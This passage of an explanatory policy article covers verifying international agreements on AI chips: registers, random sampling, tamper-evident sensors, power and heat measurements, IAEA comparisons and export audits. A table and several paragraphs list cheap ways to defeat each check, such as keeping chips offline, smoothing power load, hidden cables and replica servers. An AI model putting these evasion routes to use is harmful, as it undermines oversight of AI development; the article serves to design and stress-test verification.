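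Their argument is convincing for new chips but weaker for those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, further work could trace much of the rest but would probably leave around a million unaccounted for, while the example needs only 5,000. Old chips also become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year.

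For new chips, Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody, which records a chip's owners and locations from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors check the record by sampling. Suppose 5,000 of a million registered chips are missing, or 0.5%. If the Verifier picks 600 at random and asks to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This works equally well whether the chips are in one building or twenty. But honest owners also lose chips to breakdowns, so all owners would have to keep their broken chips for inspection. Otherwise a cheat could report diverted chips as broken.

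Inspectors also have to recognise fakes. Avellar and Grunewald report that the defendants in the alleged Supermicro smuggling case showed inspectors replica servers that didn't work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and that nobody has tampered with its labels. They give shipping documents their lowest rating for effectiveness, partly because companies can forge them.

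### The measurements compared

| Measurement | Physical limit | Added assumptions | Cheapest known way round | What is guaranteed if the assumptions hold | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply delay | Nothing outruns light | Landmark is honest; nobody has copied the key | Keep the chip offline | The chip is within a certain distance | NVIDIA's software covers over 100,000 chips |
| Electricity use | Computing needs energy | Meter covers every supply; chip efficiency is known | Overstate the energy that declared work needs | A ceiling on the site's computing | Meters exist; researchers have tested the accounting only on single chips |
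| Power pattern | None that is firm | Reference recordings are honest | Smooth the load | Nothing; a strong rhythm is only evidence of synchronised work | Tests on up to eight chips, and simulated sites |
| Heat from orbit | Energy leaves as heat | All the cooling is visible; its capacity is known | Use many small sites | A ceiling on the site's sustained power | In use for large sites |
| Cap on outbound data | A link carries limited data | Every link has a counter | Carry out a drive | A minimum time to copy the weights | Anthropic uses one but hasn't published the limit |
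| Slow links between chips | A link carries limited data | No hidden cable or radio; training needs large exchanges | Add one hidden cable | A ceiling on the data that pods exchange | Could be ready in under two years |

### Why several checks can fail together

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. This is reasonable for a power meter and a whistleblower, which fail for different reasons, but less true of delay checks, counts of silent chips and random inspections, because they all rely on the same register.

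Suppose each of these three checks would miss a violation 20% of the time. If they failed independently, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that the diverted chips were never in the register, all three will miss them at least 10% of the time. Adding a fourth check that uses the register can't lower that 10% minimum.

Similarly, a crew that can bring an unmetered power cable into a building can bring in a network cable by the same route, bypassing both the meter and the link limits. If all the sensors have the same design, one flaw could also compromise every site.

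The Verifier therefore gains most by adding evidence that doesn't depend on the register or on access to the building. Satellite images are one source, though they are weak at detecting small sites. The people involved in a project are probably a better source. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 529 in Meta's on Llama 3, and a secret project also needs builders and suppliers. The researchers suggest that employees routinely visit an office secured by the Verifier, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. It is unclear how well this would work, because a state can choose loyal staff and tell each of them only part of the plan. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

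### Seals, sensors and surprise visits

The Prover must not be able to tamper with the sensors in its building, and it must be sure that they aren't spying devices. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides approve one simple design. The Prover could scan the sensors and take apart a random sample, while the Verifier could put the sensors in tamper-evident cases and regularly inspect some of them.

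*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that engineers could add basic tamper-evident enclosures to existing data centres within one to three years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more ambitious enclosure that erases the chip's signing key when it detects tampering. The chip could then no longer produce valid attestations, so the Verifier might learn of the problem before the next visit. Seals and cameras are simpler, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that there are limits to how thorough inspections can be, and favours hardware that prevents tampering.

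Nuclear safeguards show that states will accept this kind of intrusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras in 2023. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors can demand one form of access within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours.

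Inspecting the world's large data centres would be a task of similar size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, many of which have few AI chips. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so routinely visiting all of them would require a much larger agency.

Seals also suit nuclear material better than AI servers. A container of spent fuel can stay shut for years, but technicians have to open server racks to replace parts. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Not all of these required someone to touch the hardware, but inspectors would still have to distinguish many honest repairs from tampering. Even in the nuclear field, adversaries have reportedly compromised some seals, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled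 Guarantees*.

### What the Prover gives away

Monitoring also creates risks for honest states. The information needed to check declared work is especially sensitive because it includes model weights, training data and code. Detailed power readings can reveal what kind of model a chip is running, and a rival could use a register of chips to target its missiles. Baker and colleagues think states could accept the targeting risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

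They propose trusted clusters to protect the code and weights. The Verifier supplies and guards the computers that re-run the declared work, while the Prover controls everything that leaves the room. The output could be a single message that the work passed or failed. This is another egress limit, but here the Prover uses it to keep the Verifier from taking secrets. Sensors could be restricted in a similar way, with no internet connection and with inspectors reading the results on site under supervision.

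These safeguards make investigations harder. If the work fails and the inspector learns nothing more, neither side can easily tell a violation from a fault in the test. Human auditors could ask further questions, but each answer would reveal a little more. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI might eventually do the auditing instead, because the Prover could have the AI's memory wiped afterwards. Both sides would have to trust the auditing model.

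Checking also puts users' privacy at risk, because the operator can re-run a sample of a chatbot's answers only if it keeps the questions, which may contain medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit storage to perhaps a few days, or let large customers keep their own records. They estimate storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Sensors would probably cost far more if every chip needed one, because NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

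### Uses that don't need a treaty

Companies could use some of these tools now to protect their own models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out protections for sites that hold valuable weights, including entrances that stop one person from following another in, shielding against radio signals, and AI chips that run only approved code. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, companies are likely to develop tamper-resistant hardware for the same purpose, which could make later agreements cheaper to verify. Sensors are also easier to trust here because the building's owner wants them to work. But some security measures, such as encryption, can make inspections harder.

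National audits are another early use. Avellar and Grunewald list checks on exported chips that the United States could introduce within about a year. Some foreign data centres with special approval already have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which gives inspectors a record to sample from. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS also accredit private auditors, though no such scheme exists yet.

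The Chip Security Act's option of periodic audits would give such checks a clear legal basis. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that an international agreement might later need. Enforcement would test the register, the random samples and the inspectors' ability to spot replicas, but it would be a much poorer test of compute accounting.
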